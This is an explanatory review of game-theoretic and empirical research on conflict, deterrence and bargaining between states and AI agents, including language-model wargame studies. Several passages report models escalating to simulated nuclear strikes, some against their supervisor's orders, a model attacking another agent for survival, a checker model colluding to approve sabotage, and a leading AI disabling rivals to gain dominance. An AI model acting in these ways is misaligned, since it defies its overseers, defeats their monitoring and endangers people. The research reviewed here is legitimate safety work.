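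Suppose all the suspects are equally aggressive, and the evidence is four times as likely to point to the real attacker as to any particular other suspect. It then points to the right one 80 per cent of the time with two suspects, 50 per cent with five and 31 per cent with ten. A defender who needs to be 75 per cent sure would retaliate if there were two suspects but not if there were five. Adding suspects makes the attacker harder to identify, even though the evidence itself is no weaker.

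Baliga and colleagues vary how aggressive the attackers are but keep their number fixed. They prove that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others will attack as often as before or more often, because the defender now suspects them less. The result also applies to a newcomer if we treat it as an existing attacker that used to have nothing to gain from attacking. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a natural suspect because of its earlier attacks.

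A defender cannot deal with its rivals one at a time. Alexander Wolitzky explained to MIT News that a country that always blamed Russia and China first would leave North Korea and Iran free to attack.

Better detection can even make matters worse. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, attacker A takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and attacker B takes half. The defender, who again needs to be 75 per cent sure before acting, misses a third of A's attacks. But evidence against A is right 76 per cent of the time and evidence against B is always right, so the defender acts on both.

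New sensors then detect all of A's attacks, but the ones the defender used to miss now look like B's. Evidence against B is now right only 38 per cent of the time, so the defender stops acting on it and B attacks at every opportunity. Some of these attacks look like A's, so evidence against A is now right only 62 per cent of the time. The defender stops retaliating altogether, so A also attacks at every opportunity.

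More precise evidence can also make attacks more likely. Suppose investigators learn that North Korean attacks sometimes contain a distinctive piece of code. If an attack lacks that code, they may doubt other evidence that North Korea was responsible. With the illustrative payoffs used by Baliga and colleagues, the chance of an attack rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

Some improvements always help in the model, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks whose source is clear. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds, in a model with one attacker, that a defender may also be able to deter attacks by signalling its ability to retaliate. None of this would deter someone who did not mind dying, and retaliation comes too late if the first attack is itself a global catastrophe.

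### Can defence keep up?

Defenders have less need to identify attackers if they can block attacks. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In their simple models of both ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours attackers at low levels and defenders at high levels.

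To see why, suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them with equal skill. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first, because an attacker and a defender who both search badly usually find different flaws. Once both search well, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds.

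The number of attackers matters much less once defenders find almost all the flaws. If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, going from one attacker to fifty raises the chance of a successful attack from 61 per cent to almost 100. If each side finds 99 per cent, the chance rises only from 9.5 to 9.6 per cent, because all fifty attackers are looking for the same few remaining flaws.

This result is encouraging for a world with many attackers, but it depends on the number of flaws being limited and on people installing the fixes. New software brings new flaws, and a hospital may run old equipment for years. The pattern also may not hold for other weapons. For example, learning how to make a pathogen more contagious does not necessarily show anyone how to stop it.

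*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues from a model of two states that a moderate offensive advantage is the worst case, because states must arm heavily to deter each other, and they fight large wars when deterrence fails. With a greater advantage, wars are more likely but tend to be smaller and quicker. But smaller, quicker wars are not much of an improvement if even a short one could cause a global catastrophe.

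### How fast do dangerous capabilities spread?

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today, 81 years after the first nuclear test, nine countries have them. Treaties, alliances and the difficulty of making plutonium or highly enriched uranium helped limit the spread.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous in general. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or any other usual example. He also worries that reasoning from extreme but very unlikely cases leads to bad policy. The lack of a trend in past harm is some evidence against rapid change, but data on past harm would not reflect a new weapon that nobody had used yet.

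AI could spread much faster than nuclear weapons because people can copy a trained model at almost no cost. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate covered only general ability, and causing a catastrophe may also require materials, practical skill and time. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, though a company can withdraw or add safeguards to a model it keeps on its own servers.

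A delay helps if defenders get the new capability first and act on it. Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and attackers get an equally good one three months later. A company that fixes its software in two months finishes a month before attackers get their model, but a hospital that takes a year is exposed for nine months.

### One dominant actor or several?

If the danger grows with the number of actors, it might seem safer for one actor to hold all the dangerous power. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely this is with superintelligent AI and whether it would be good for humanity.

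In their simplest model, the first powerful AI tries to disable the second before it can defend itself. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the second AI is ready after 18 days and survives. If the lag is 60 days, the leader wins. It also wins with no lag at all if attacks take less time to prepare than defences.

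In later versions, each AI decides whether an attack is worthwhile. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack unless it would lose a lot by failing, for example because other AIs would stop trading with it. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, since a stronger rival may be about to attack. A single winner also becomes less likely as the number of AIs grows, because the winner would have to defeat all the others.

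The models assume that the AIs seek power and can improve themselves, and that a successful attack permanently disables its target. They also leave out the possibility that people might decide not to build such systems, or might detect and switch off the dangerous ones. The models are therefore more useful for identifying what would favour a single winner than for predicting whether there will be one.

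Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several superintelligent AIs to one. If each had a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single AI would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would. Those AIs could defend human interests, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that persistent conflict between the AIs could reverse this conclusion, because the fighting might kill humans.

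The preference also depends on how many hostile AIs it would take to cause a catastrophe. If each of ten AIs has an independent 10 per cent chance of sharing our values, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one does. If one friendly AI could protect us from the rest, ten would be much safer than one. But if one hostile AI could destroy us despite the others, we would be safe only if all ten were friendly, and the chance of that is one in ten billion.

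A similar choice arises with human governments. Suppose five states each have a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 8 per cent. If a single state held all the dangerous technology and had the same 1 per cent risk, the chance would be 61 per cent. If that state also had a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance of avoiding both disasters would still be 48 per cent. But if each state's yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, five states would have a 78 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while a single state would have a 76 per cent chance of avoiding both catastrophe and tyranny.

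These figures don't include the danger of going from five states to one. Four of them would have to give up their weapons or lose them by force. Any state that expected this would have the same reason to fight a preventive war as the declining state in Powell's model.

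## Would AI agents avoid these failures or make them worse?

The case for having several powerful AI systems instead of one depends on whether those systems would ruin each other and everyone nearby by fighting. The same question arises if people stay in charge but delegate more bargaining and military planning to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking many steps on their own. Such agents might prove their intentions in ways no human leader can, but they might also commit themselves to threats that nobody can call off.

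*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together, as when two self-driving cars swerve into each other while trying to avoid a crash. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Examples include wars and fishing fleets that empty a lake. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between pricing programs that keep prices high. Miscoordination and conflict are both roughly coordination failures as defined in the first section, while colluding agents coordinate successfully at other people's expense.

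### Agents that can read each other's code

A leader who promises peace may be lying, and nobody can look inside the leader's head to check. An AI agent is a program, so a rival that could read the program might learn what it would do. In *Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player hands in a program that will choose for it, and each program can read the other before choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could hand in this program:

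> Read the other player's program. If it is identical to this one, stay peaceful. If it differs in any way, attack.

With the starting payoffs from the first section, each player then gets 3. A player who switched to any other program would face an attack and get at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so mutual peace is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

This program is very brittle, because if two players wrote the same rule in slightly different words, their programs would attack each other. Caspar Oesterheld (2018) designed a sturdier one that does not need matching text. Suppose it stays peaceful 5 per cent of the time without checking anything. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. Two such programs simulate each other until one simulation stays peaceful without checking. Every earlier simulation then copies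 that choice, so both programs stay peaceful. A program that always attacked would earn only 1.2 on average against this one, because it would be attacked 95 per cent of the time.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that these results are still mostly theoretical. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal how it would act in a crisis. A rival could learn more by running a copy many times, but would have to verify that the copy matched the system in charge. If states could overcome these difficulties, a rising power might escape the commitment problem behind preventive war by handing its future bargaining to a program that was bound to keep its promises.

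Readable programs can also enforce very unequal deals. Tennenholtz proved that they can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, which is 1 in this game. Suppose A's program attacks half the time if B's program always stays peaceful, and every time otherwise. B gets 1.5 on average if its program always stays peaceful and at most 1 if it doesn't, so B does best to stay peaceful, and A gets 4 on average. If A can commit to its program before B does, it can keep most of what the two sides gain by avoiding mutual attack.

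### Racing to commit

In *The Commitment Races Problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) warned that this advantage could lead agents to commit too early. In the game of chicken, an attacker gets 5 if its rival gives way, but both get −10 if neither does. If one agent visibly commits to attacking, its rival gets 0 by giving way and −10 by attacking, so a rational rival gives way. Each agent therefore has reason to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully about the consequences. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, both get −10.

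Faster agents could make such collisions more likely. Suppose each side commits at a random moment within ten seconds, unless it has learned that the other has committed. If the news takes one second to arrive, both sides commit 19 per cent of the time. If both agents become five times as fast, the ten seconds shrink to two. If the news still takes one second, both sides then commit 75 per cent of the time.

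Human negotiators can often back down from a commitment, though doing so hurts their reputation somewhat. This makes their threats less convincing, but it lets them stop if they have misjudged a rival or received a false alarm. A machine that had to retaliate whenever a satellite reported missiles would have done so in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged such a report to be a false alarm.

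The power to commit can also protect an agent from threats. Suppose a threatener gains 10 if the target gives in, but loses 2 if it has to carry out the threat. Making the threat is worthwhile if the chance that the target will give in is more than one in six. A target that could prove it would never give in would remove the reason to threaten it. But the threatener might have committed to carrying out the threat before seeing the proof, or might have resolved to ignore such proofs to discourage targets from using them. It would then carry out the threat, even though it made the threat only because it expected the target to give in.

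### Why aligned systems might still fail to bargain

Jesse Clifton (2019) set out a research agenda on these problems in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton asks when such systems could make believable commitments, how they could bargain peacefully, and how systems trained separately by different developers would treat each other.

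Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that these problems would remain even if every system were aligned with its developers' goals. The American and Soviet governments of 1962 both saw nuclear war as a moral catastrophe and still came close to fighting one. Torges doubts that making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would have guaranteed peace, because some obstacles to a deal do not come from a lack of intelligence.

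One obstacle is that there may be several reasonable deals. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are dividing a territory. One plan is worth 8 to A and 3 to B, while another is worth 5 to each. If A's developers built it to seek the largest total and B's developers built it to seek equality, the systems will insist on different plans. Both would rather accept either plan than fight, but each may have a policy of refusing deals it considers unfair, since a system that accepted anything would be easy to exploit.

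People show similar differences. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Torges cites research in which the average offer among Western students was usually 42 to 48 per cent, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. There is also some evidence that people cooperate less with players from other cultures, though distrust of strangers could explain this.

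Hammond and colleagues found that AI models can miscoordinate even when they share a goal. They trained one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model had learned a workable rule, but the two rules were incompatible. Bargaining is harder than this because each side also prefers its own rule.

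AI systems may also disagree about which threats are real. Suppose A would lose 10 by conceding to B and 100 in a war. A should concede if it thinks B's threat is more than 10 per cent likely to be genuine. If A has trained mostly against bluffers and puts the chance at 5 per cent, it will refuse. If B has trained against rivals that usually concede, it may make a genuine threat and expect it to work. The two would then go to war even though each drew a sensible conclusion from its own experience.

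Torges argues that more capable AI systems would not necessarily resolve such disagreements, because any method of resolving them would favour one side and the systems would therefore have to bargain over the method too. They might reason their way to a principle that both sides could accept, but there is no guarantee that developers will build systems inclined to do so.

The danger is smaller if systems refuse unfair offers only some of the time, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2013. Suppose B thinks an equal split of 10 is fair, but A demands 6. If both get nothing when they fail to agree, B can refuse slightly more than one time in six. A then expects slightly less than the 5 it would get from an equal split, so it gains nothing by demanding more. If A would instead lose 100 when they fail to agree, B needs to refuse only about 1 per cent of the time. More destructive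 weapons would therefore make breakdowns rarer under this policy, though each would be much worse. The policy deters unfair demands only if A knows about it and responds to it.

Torges thinks today's developers may find it easier to reach an agreement than their future systems would, because the developers don't yet know which bargaining rule will favour them but can already see that a clash would be bad. They could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways, or build one system together. In a close race, however, each developer may settle how its system bargains before seeing what the other has chosen. If one developer is clearly ahead, the other can adapt to its choice.

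Nearly identical systems might also cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does. In the prisoner's dilemma with the starting payoffs, an agent that reasons this way prefers peace if it thinks the chance of its rival making the same choice is above five sevenths (about 71 per cent). Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Critics point out that the agent's choice does not cause its rival's, so attacking still gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the rival has decided.

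### Making a failed bargain less destructive

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to limit the damage from failed bargaining without first agreeing who should give way. Their *safe Pareto improvement* changes the agents' instructions so that, however the agents would have played under the original ones, nobody ends up worse off and somebody may end up better off.

Suppose two owners let AI agents play chicken for them. The owners agree that if both agents attack, the result will be a skirmish in which each side loses 1, instead of a war in which each side loses 10. They also instruct the agents to choose as they would have if a war were still at stake. The agents' choices therefore stay the same, and the only change is that a double attack does much less damage.

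If each agent attacks one time in six, as in one of the equilibria from the first section, the agreement raises each owner's average payoff from 2.5 to 2.75. The owners don't need to know how often the agents will attack, because the agreement helps both owners whenever the agents collide and changes nothing otherwise. They also don't need to agree on what outcome would be fair.

The improvement depends on the agents following this odd instruction. If they took the milder skirmish into account, each would attack two thirds of the time in the corresponding equilibrium, and each owner's average payoff would fall to 1. An owner would also have reason to cheat, because if only one agent knew that a collision would be mild, it would attack every time and get an average payoff of 4. Each owner therefore has to be able to check the other's instructions. The side that did badly in a skirmish might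 also start a real war. If several improvements are possible, the owners may disagree about which to adopt, which brings back part of the original bargaining problem.

### Early wargames with language models

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents handle conflict by putting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of imaginary states. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an influential study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model controlled all eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing their actions from a list of 27 that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each model played ten games from a neutral start, ten after an invasion and ten after a cyberattack.

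All five models escalated early in the games. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most. This suggests that such training may reduce aggression, but one model is weak evidence. Developers have long since replaced all five models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

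Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version with a small model from the French company Mistral. They scored each action from −2 for measures such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear attack. The average score was 6.37 with the original instructions. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the average to 2.76, and reducing the randomness of its answers to almost nothing cut it to 3.33.

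The model chose about six nuclear actions in ten games with the original instructions and none with a prompt about de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their results show that careful users can reduce escalation, but careless or aggressive users could presumably increase it. With only ten games, the true rate of nuclear attacks under the de-escalation prompt could also be as high as one game in four. The study did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their other aims, which would matter to an official using such a system.

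### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose their actual action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Once a side reached the nuclear part of the list, an accident could escalate its action beyond what it had chosen. Only that side knew the escalation was an accident.

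In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached what Payne classes as tactical nuclear use or higher. This category includes threats against cities, so nuclear weapons may have been used in somewhat fewer games. Of the three all-out nuclear attacks, Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. After nuclear threats and strikes, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

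GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it usually held back, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level every time and won six games out of eight. Rivals that had learned to predict restraint from it were sometimes unprepared when it escalated. Someone who tested it only without deadlines could have concluded that it was safely cautious.

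Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them. Two of the deadline scenarios also told the players that their survival was at stake. But GPT-5.2 also escalated in a contest over mineral rights, where defeat meant economic decline rather than destruction, so the deadline itself probably mattered.

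### How much do the rules explain?

The scoring in Payne's simulation strongly favoured escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A side that conceded while its rival stood firm therefore lost territory. An all-out attack could win the game before the victim had a turn to retaliate. The rules thus created a first-strike advantage without a reliable second-strike capability, which gives even perfectly rational players strong reasons to attack.

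The instructions also encouraged nuclear use. One scenario described an imminent attack in which the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A player that believed this had little reason to wait. The high rate of nuclear use therefore does not show that the models would recommend using nuclear weapons to a government that faced retaliation and had other options.

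However, the rules were the same for every model, so they cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond hinting that they might use nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. The models seem to have different tendencies in a crisis, although 21 games are too few to measure them well.

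A model's choices can also depend on the role it is asked to play and how the decision is presented. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that tested seven models on 400 scenarios. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine chose an action when the researchers presented the decision as an academic game.

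Some models may therefore behave more aggressively in a game than they would if they thought the decision was real. But describing a situation as a game can also make a model less aggressive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulated world where they were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. These percentages are consistent with as few as six trials of each version. Claude Sonnet 4 attacked in neither version, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time in both.

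Researchers can often make escalation rarer by changing the prompt, but this is only partly reassuring. In a real crisis, officials would have to describe the situation to the model, and if they were frightened, they might describe it much as Payne's scenarios did. Instructions may not be a reliable safeguard either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* cites experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025) on 12 models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Models with better reasoning were not reliably safer.

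### Fear, messages and a third player

A simpler game makes it easier to see what the models are responding to. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In each round, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The payoffs were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. All games lasted at most ten rounds, but the agents knew this in only one version.

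| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars in which more than one agent attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 52% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% | 78% |
| Two agents, known to last ten rounds | 100% | 65% |
| Two agents with public messages | 42.5% | 21% |

Adding a third agent made war more common, both because one more agent could start it and because each agent was more likely to attack. About half of all agents attacked in the two-player games, compared with 62 per cent in the three-player games.

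When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. In the last round, an agent has no future rounds to protect, so it has reason to attack. If both agents expect this, they also have reason to attack in round nine, and so on back to the start. Three quarters of these wars began in the first round. People who play prisoner's dilemmas of known length often cooperate until near the end, so the models' skill at following this argument may have made them worse at keeping the peace.

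Public messages reduced war even though they were not binding. Chat had a similar effect on the students in Nanjing who played the preventive war game. GPT-5 sometimes proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance. But messages also left peaceful agents open to exploitation. When war did break out in the version with messages, usually only one side had attacked.

The models again differed greatly, with GPT-5 fighting in 96 per cent of its games across all versions and Sonnet in 33 per cent. Sonnet never started a war in the basic version but fought in every game of known length. A model that looks peaceful under one set of rules may fight under another, as Payne also found with GPT-5.2.

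Chupilkin recorded the reasons the agents gave before acting. GPT-5 often wrote that attacking would at least avoid the worst outcome, which was to do nothing while the other agent attacked. This reasoning resembles the fear that drives preemptive attacks, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. The reasoning is also a natural response to the instructions, which ranked the outcomes without specifying how much better or worse each one was. Without knowing how bad being attacked would be, an agent cannot judge how much risk is worth taking for peace.

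Models can also damage a shared resource without attacking anyone. Hammond and colleagues describe a test called GovSim, in which 15 models managed a fishery, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models avoided collapse in only 54 per cent of cases.

### More dangerous weapons, newer models and human players

None of these experiments tests the main claim of the deterrence models, that rivals become more peaceful when war would be ruinous for both. To test it, researchers would need to have the same agents play the same game several times, raising the damage from each kind of attack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is a step toward such a test. It compares scenarios with and without wording about a threat to the state's survival and about the type of nuclear weapon available, but it estimates only the combined effect of these cues. Reading about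 a more powerful weapon is also different from playing a game in which both sides can use it and retaliate.

Comparisons with people are also limited. According to Payne, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. They also reacted strongly to changes in the scenario but hardly distinguished between kinds of opponent. These results fit the concern that AI advisers could make a crisis worse, but the models date from 2024 or earlier.

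Even the models that Payne and Chupilkin tested in the 2026 studies now have successors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The newer models may be less aggressive, or better at recognizing when an attack would benefit them, and results from the older models cannot show which. Researchers would have to repeat the tests with each new model, and under different rules, deadlines and descriptions of the stakes.

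### When cooperation is the danger

Much of this research is about how AI agents could cooperate better, but cooperation between them can also harm people. After petrol stations in Germany began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28 per cent in places with only two competing stations, according to a study that Hammond and colleagues describe. Such algorithms can learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable, even if nobody programs them to collude.

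Collusion could be much more serious if people rely on some AI systems to watch others. For example, a developer might use one model to check another's work for signs of sabotage. If the two cooperated, the checker could approve work it should have reported. Many OpenAI agents have already acted together in a real attack, against Hugging Face in July 2026.

The abilities that could help agents avoid war could also help them collude. Agents that could read each other's code might make peace without trusting each other, but they could also enforce a secret agreement against their owners. Copies of one model might avoid fighting because each expects the others to choose as it does, and for the same reason they might all join an attack. Developers who want agents to cooperate therefore also need to control whom those agents cooperate with and for what purpose.

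## Which arrangements have let dangerous rivals restrain themselves?

An agreement between dangerous rivals has to be self-enforcing, which means that each side must do better by keeping it than by breaking it for as long as it lasts. This is because no court can make a great power keep a treaty, and governments can't be sure in advance that a promise will hold. Programs that could read each other's code might be able to check this, but governments can't inspect each other that way.

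### Agreements without an enforcer

In the repeated game from the first section, the prospect of future rounds could sustain peace. More generally, complying is at least as good as cheating if

*d* ≥ (temptation − mutual peace) ÷ (temptation − punishment),

where *d* is the discount factor and the punishment is what each side gets in a round once the agreement has collapsed. With the starting payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, *d* must be at least 0.5.

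A harsher punishment lowers the minimum value of *d*. If ending the agreement led to an arms race so dangerous that each side got −5 a round, *d* would need to be only 0.2. Slow detection raises the minimum. If a cheat can get 5 a round for four rounds before the other side notices, *d* has to be at least 0.84 with the milder punishment and 0.67 with the harsher one.

The injured side must also be willing to carry out the punishment. No government would start a nuclear war over one illegal radar station, so a threat to do so would deter nobody. Most arms treaties rely on the milder threat that if one side cheats, the other will start building weapons again too.

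This assumes that the victim can still respond, unlike Fearon's gunslinger who is shot in the back. Suppose a breach has some chance of disabling the victim for good, after which the cheater gets 5 in every later round. With the milder punishment, a 25 per cent chance raises the required *d* from 0.5 to 0.67, and at 50 per cent complying is no longer worthwhile, however long the future. With the harsher punishment, complying stops being worthwhile at 80 per cent.

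An outside power could change these incentives by promising to intervene, as it does in the first-strike model, but no such power stands above the United States and China. Their agreements are more likely to hold if a single breach cannot decide the contest.

### A long future makes the terms matter more

A long future makes cheating less attractive, but Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that it also makes states bargain harder. They have to agree on one of several possible deals before they can enforce it, and the longer a deal will last, the more it is worth holding out for a better one.

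For example, suppose two states get 1 a year each without an agreement. One possible agreement would give the first state 6 a year and the second 4, and another would reverse these amounts. Each state can accept 4 now, or hold out for a year in the hope that its rival will give way, and accept 4 then if it doesn't. If *d* is 0.6, holding out is never worthwhile. If *d* is 0.9, it is worthwhile when the chance that the rival will give way is more than one in six, and if *d* is 0.99, when the chance is more than about 1.5 per cent. Both states may therefore hold out for years, although each would prefer either agreement to none.

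Negotiations can thus fail because the two sides doubt they could enforce a deal, or because they are so confident of enforcing it that neither will accept the worse share. Better inspections help with the first problem but can make the second worse.

### Inspections that expose the inspected side

A state that intends to comply may still refuse inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but whatever they see could also help the other side plan an attack.

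Suppose a state would gain 20 by cheating successfully and lose 30 if inspectors caught it. To deter it, inspectors need at least a 40 per cent chance of finding the illegal weapons. If an inspector who visits the right site always notices them, inspecting 40 per cent of the sites is enough. The state might accept this if it feels safe letting its rival see up to 60 per cent of the sites. But if the weapons are small enough that an inspector overlooks them half the time, inspectors have to visit 80 per cent of the sites. That exceeds the state's limit, so no acceptable agreement is possible.

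Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had good reason to worry about inspections. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed buildings used by Saddam Hussein's security services. Weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on those services.

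The theory is hard to test, because a state that fears attack and a state that plans to cheat will both turn inspectors away. Iraq had both feared attack and cheated, hiding weapons programmes from inspectors in the early 1990s. Still, the theory explains why technology can make an agreement possible without any change in the rivals' intentions. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Khrushchev rejected the idea as a plan for espionage. Within a few years, both countries had satellites that could take such photographs without permission, so each could count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors.

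### Small steps towards trust

States can also reveal their intentions through their actions. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) models this with two states, each either benign or hostile. A benign state prefers to cooperate if the other does, as in a stag hunt, while a hostile state prefers to defect whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither knows the other's type. They interact twice, and the first interaction can have lower stakes than the second.

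In the second interaction, a benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative rival. These two payoffs are reversed for a hostile state. Either kind of state gets −1 if it is exploited and 0 if neither side cooperates. The first interaction has the same payoffs multiplied by *a*.

Suppose each state thinks the other is only 20 per cent likely to be benign, and will cooperate in the second interaction only with a state that cooperated in the first. A hostile state that exploits its rival at once expects to gain 0.4*a* and nothing later. If it pretends to be benign, it expects to lose 0.6*a* at first and gain 0.4 later, so pretending is worthwhile only if *a* is below 0.4. A benign state that cooperates expects to lose 0.4*a* at first and gain 0.4 later. If it refuses, it expects to gain 0.2*a*, so it will cooperate if *a* is below about 0.67.

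Between these two values, only benign states cooperate in the first interaction, so cooperating proves that a state is benign. Below 0.4, a hostile state loses so little by cooperating that it would cooperate too. Kydd shows that a suitable level of stakes always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. But with these payoffs, the range becomes very narrow as trust falls. If each side thinks the other is 10 per cent likely to be benign, *a* has to be between 0.2 and 0.25, and at 5 per cent, between 0.1 and 0.11. Real governments would struggle to find an issue of exactly the right importance.

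Kydd applies the theory to the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The next year, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced he would cut his forces by half a million troops. A government that planned to invade Western Europe would have been much less willing to do either.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students. Each player knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign (a third, a half or two thirds). The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to double them.

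The players responded to the stakes roughly as Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so cooperating revealed little about whether a player was benign. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85 per cent, but few players risked cooperating. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first round's stakes were between these extremes.

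Benign pairs cooperated much less often than the theory predicts, though. It predicts that they will always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. When trust was lowest, 60 to 80 per cent of them failed to cooperate in that round even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes conclude that costly signals ease the security dilemma without removing it. The students had only one chance to reassure each partner and could not talk, which may have made trust harder to build. But they also knew the exact odds that their partner was hostile, which no government knows about a rival.

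### Five attempts to limit dangerous weapons

| Arrangement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | All nuclear weapons | An international body would run dangerous nuclear plants and inspect everywhere | The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb in 1949 |
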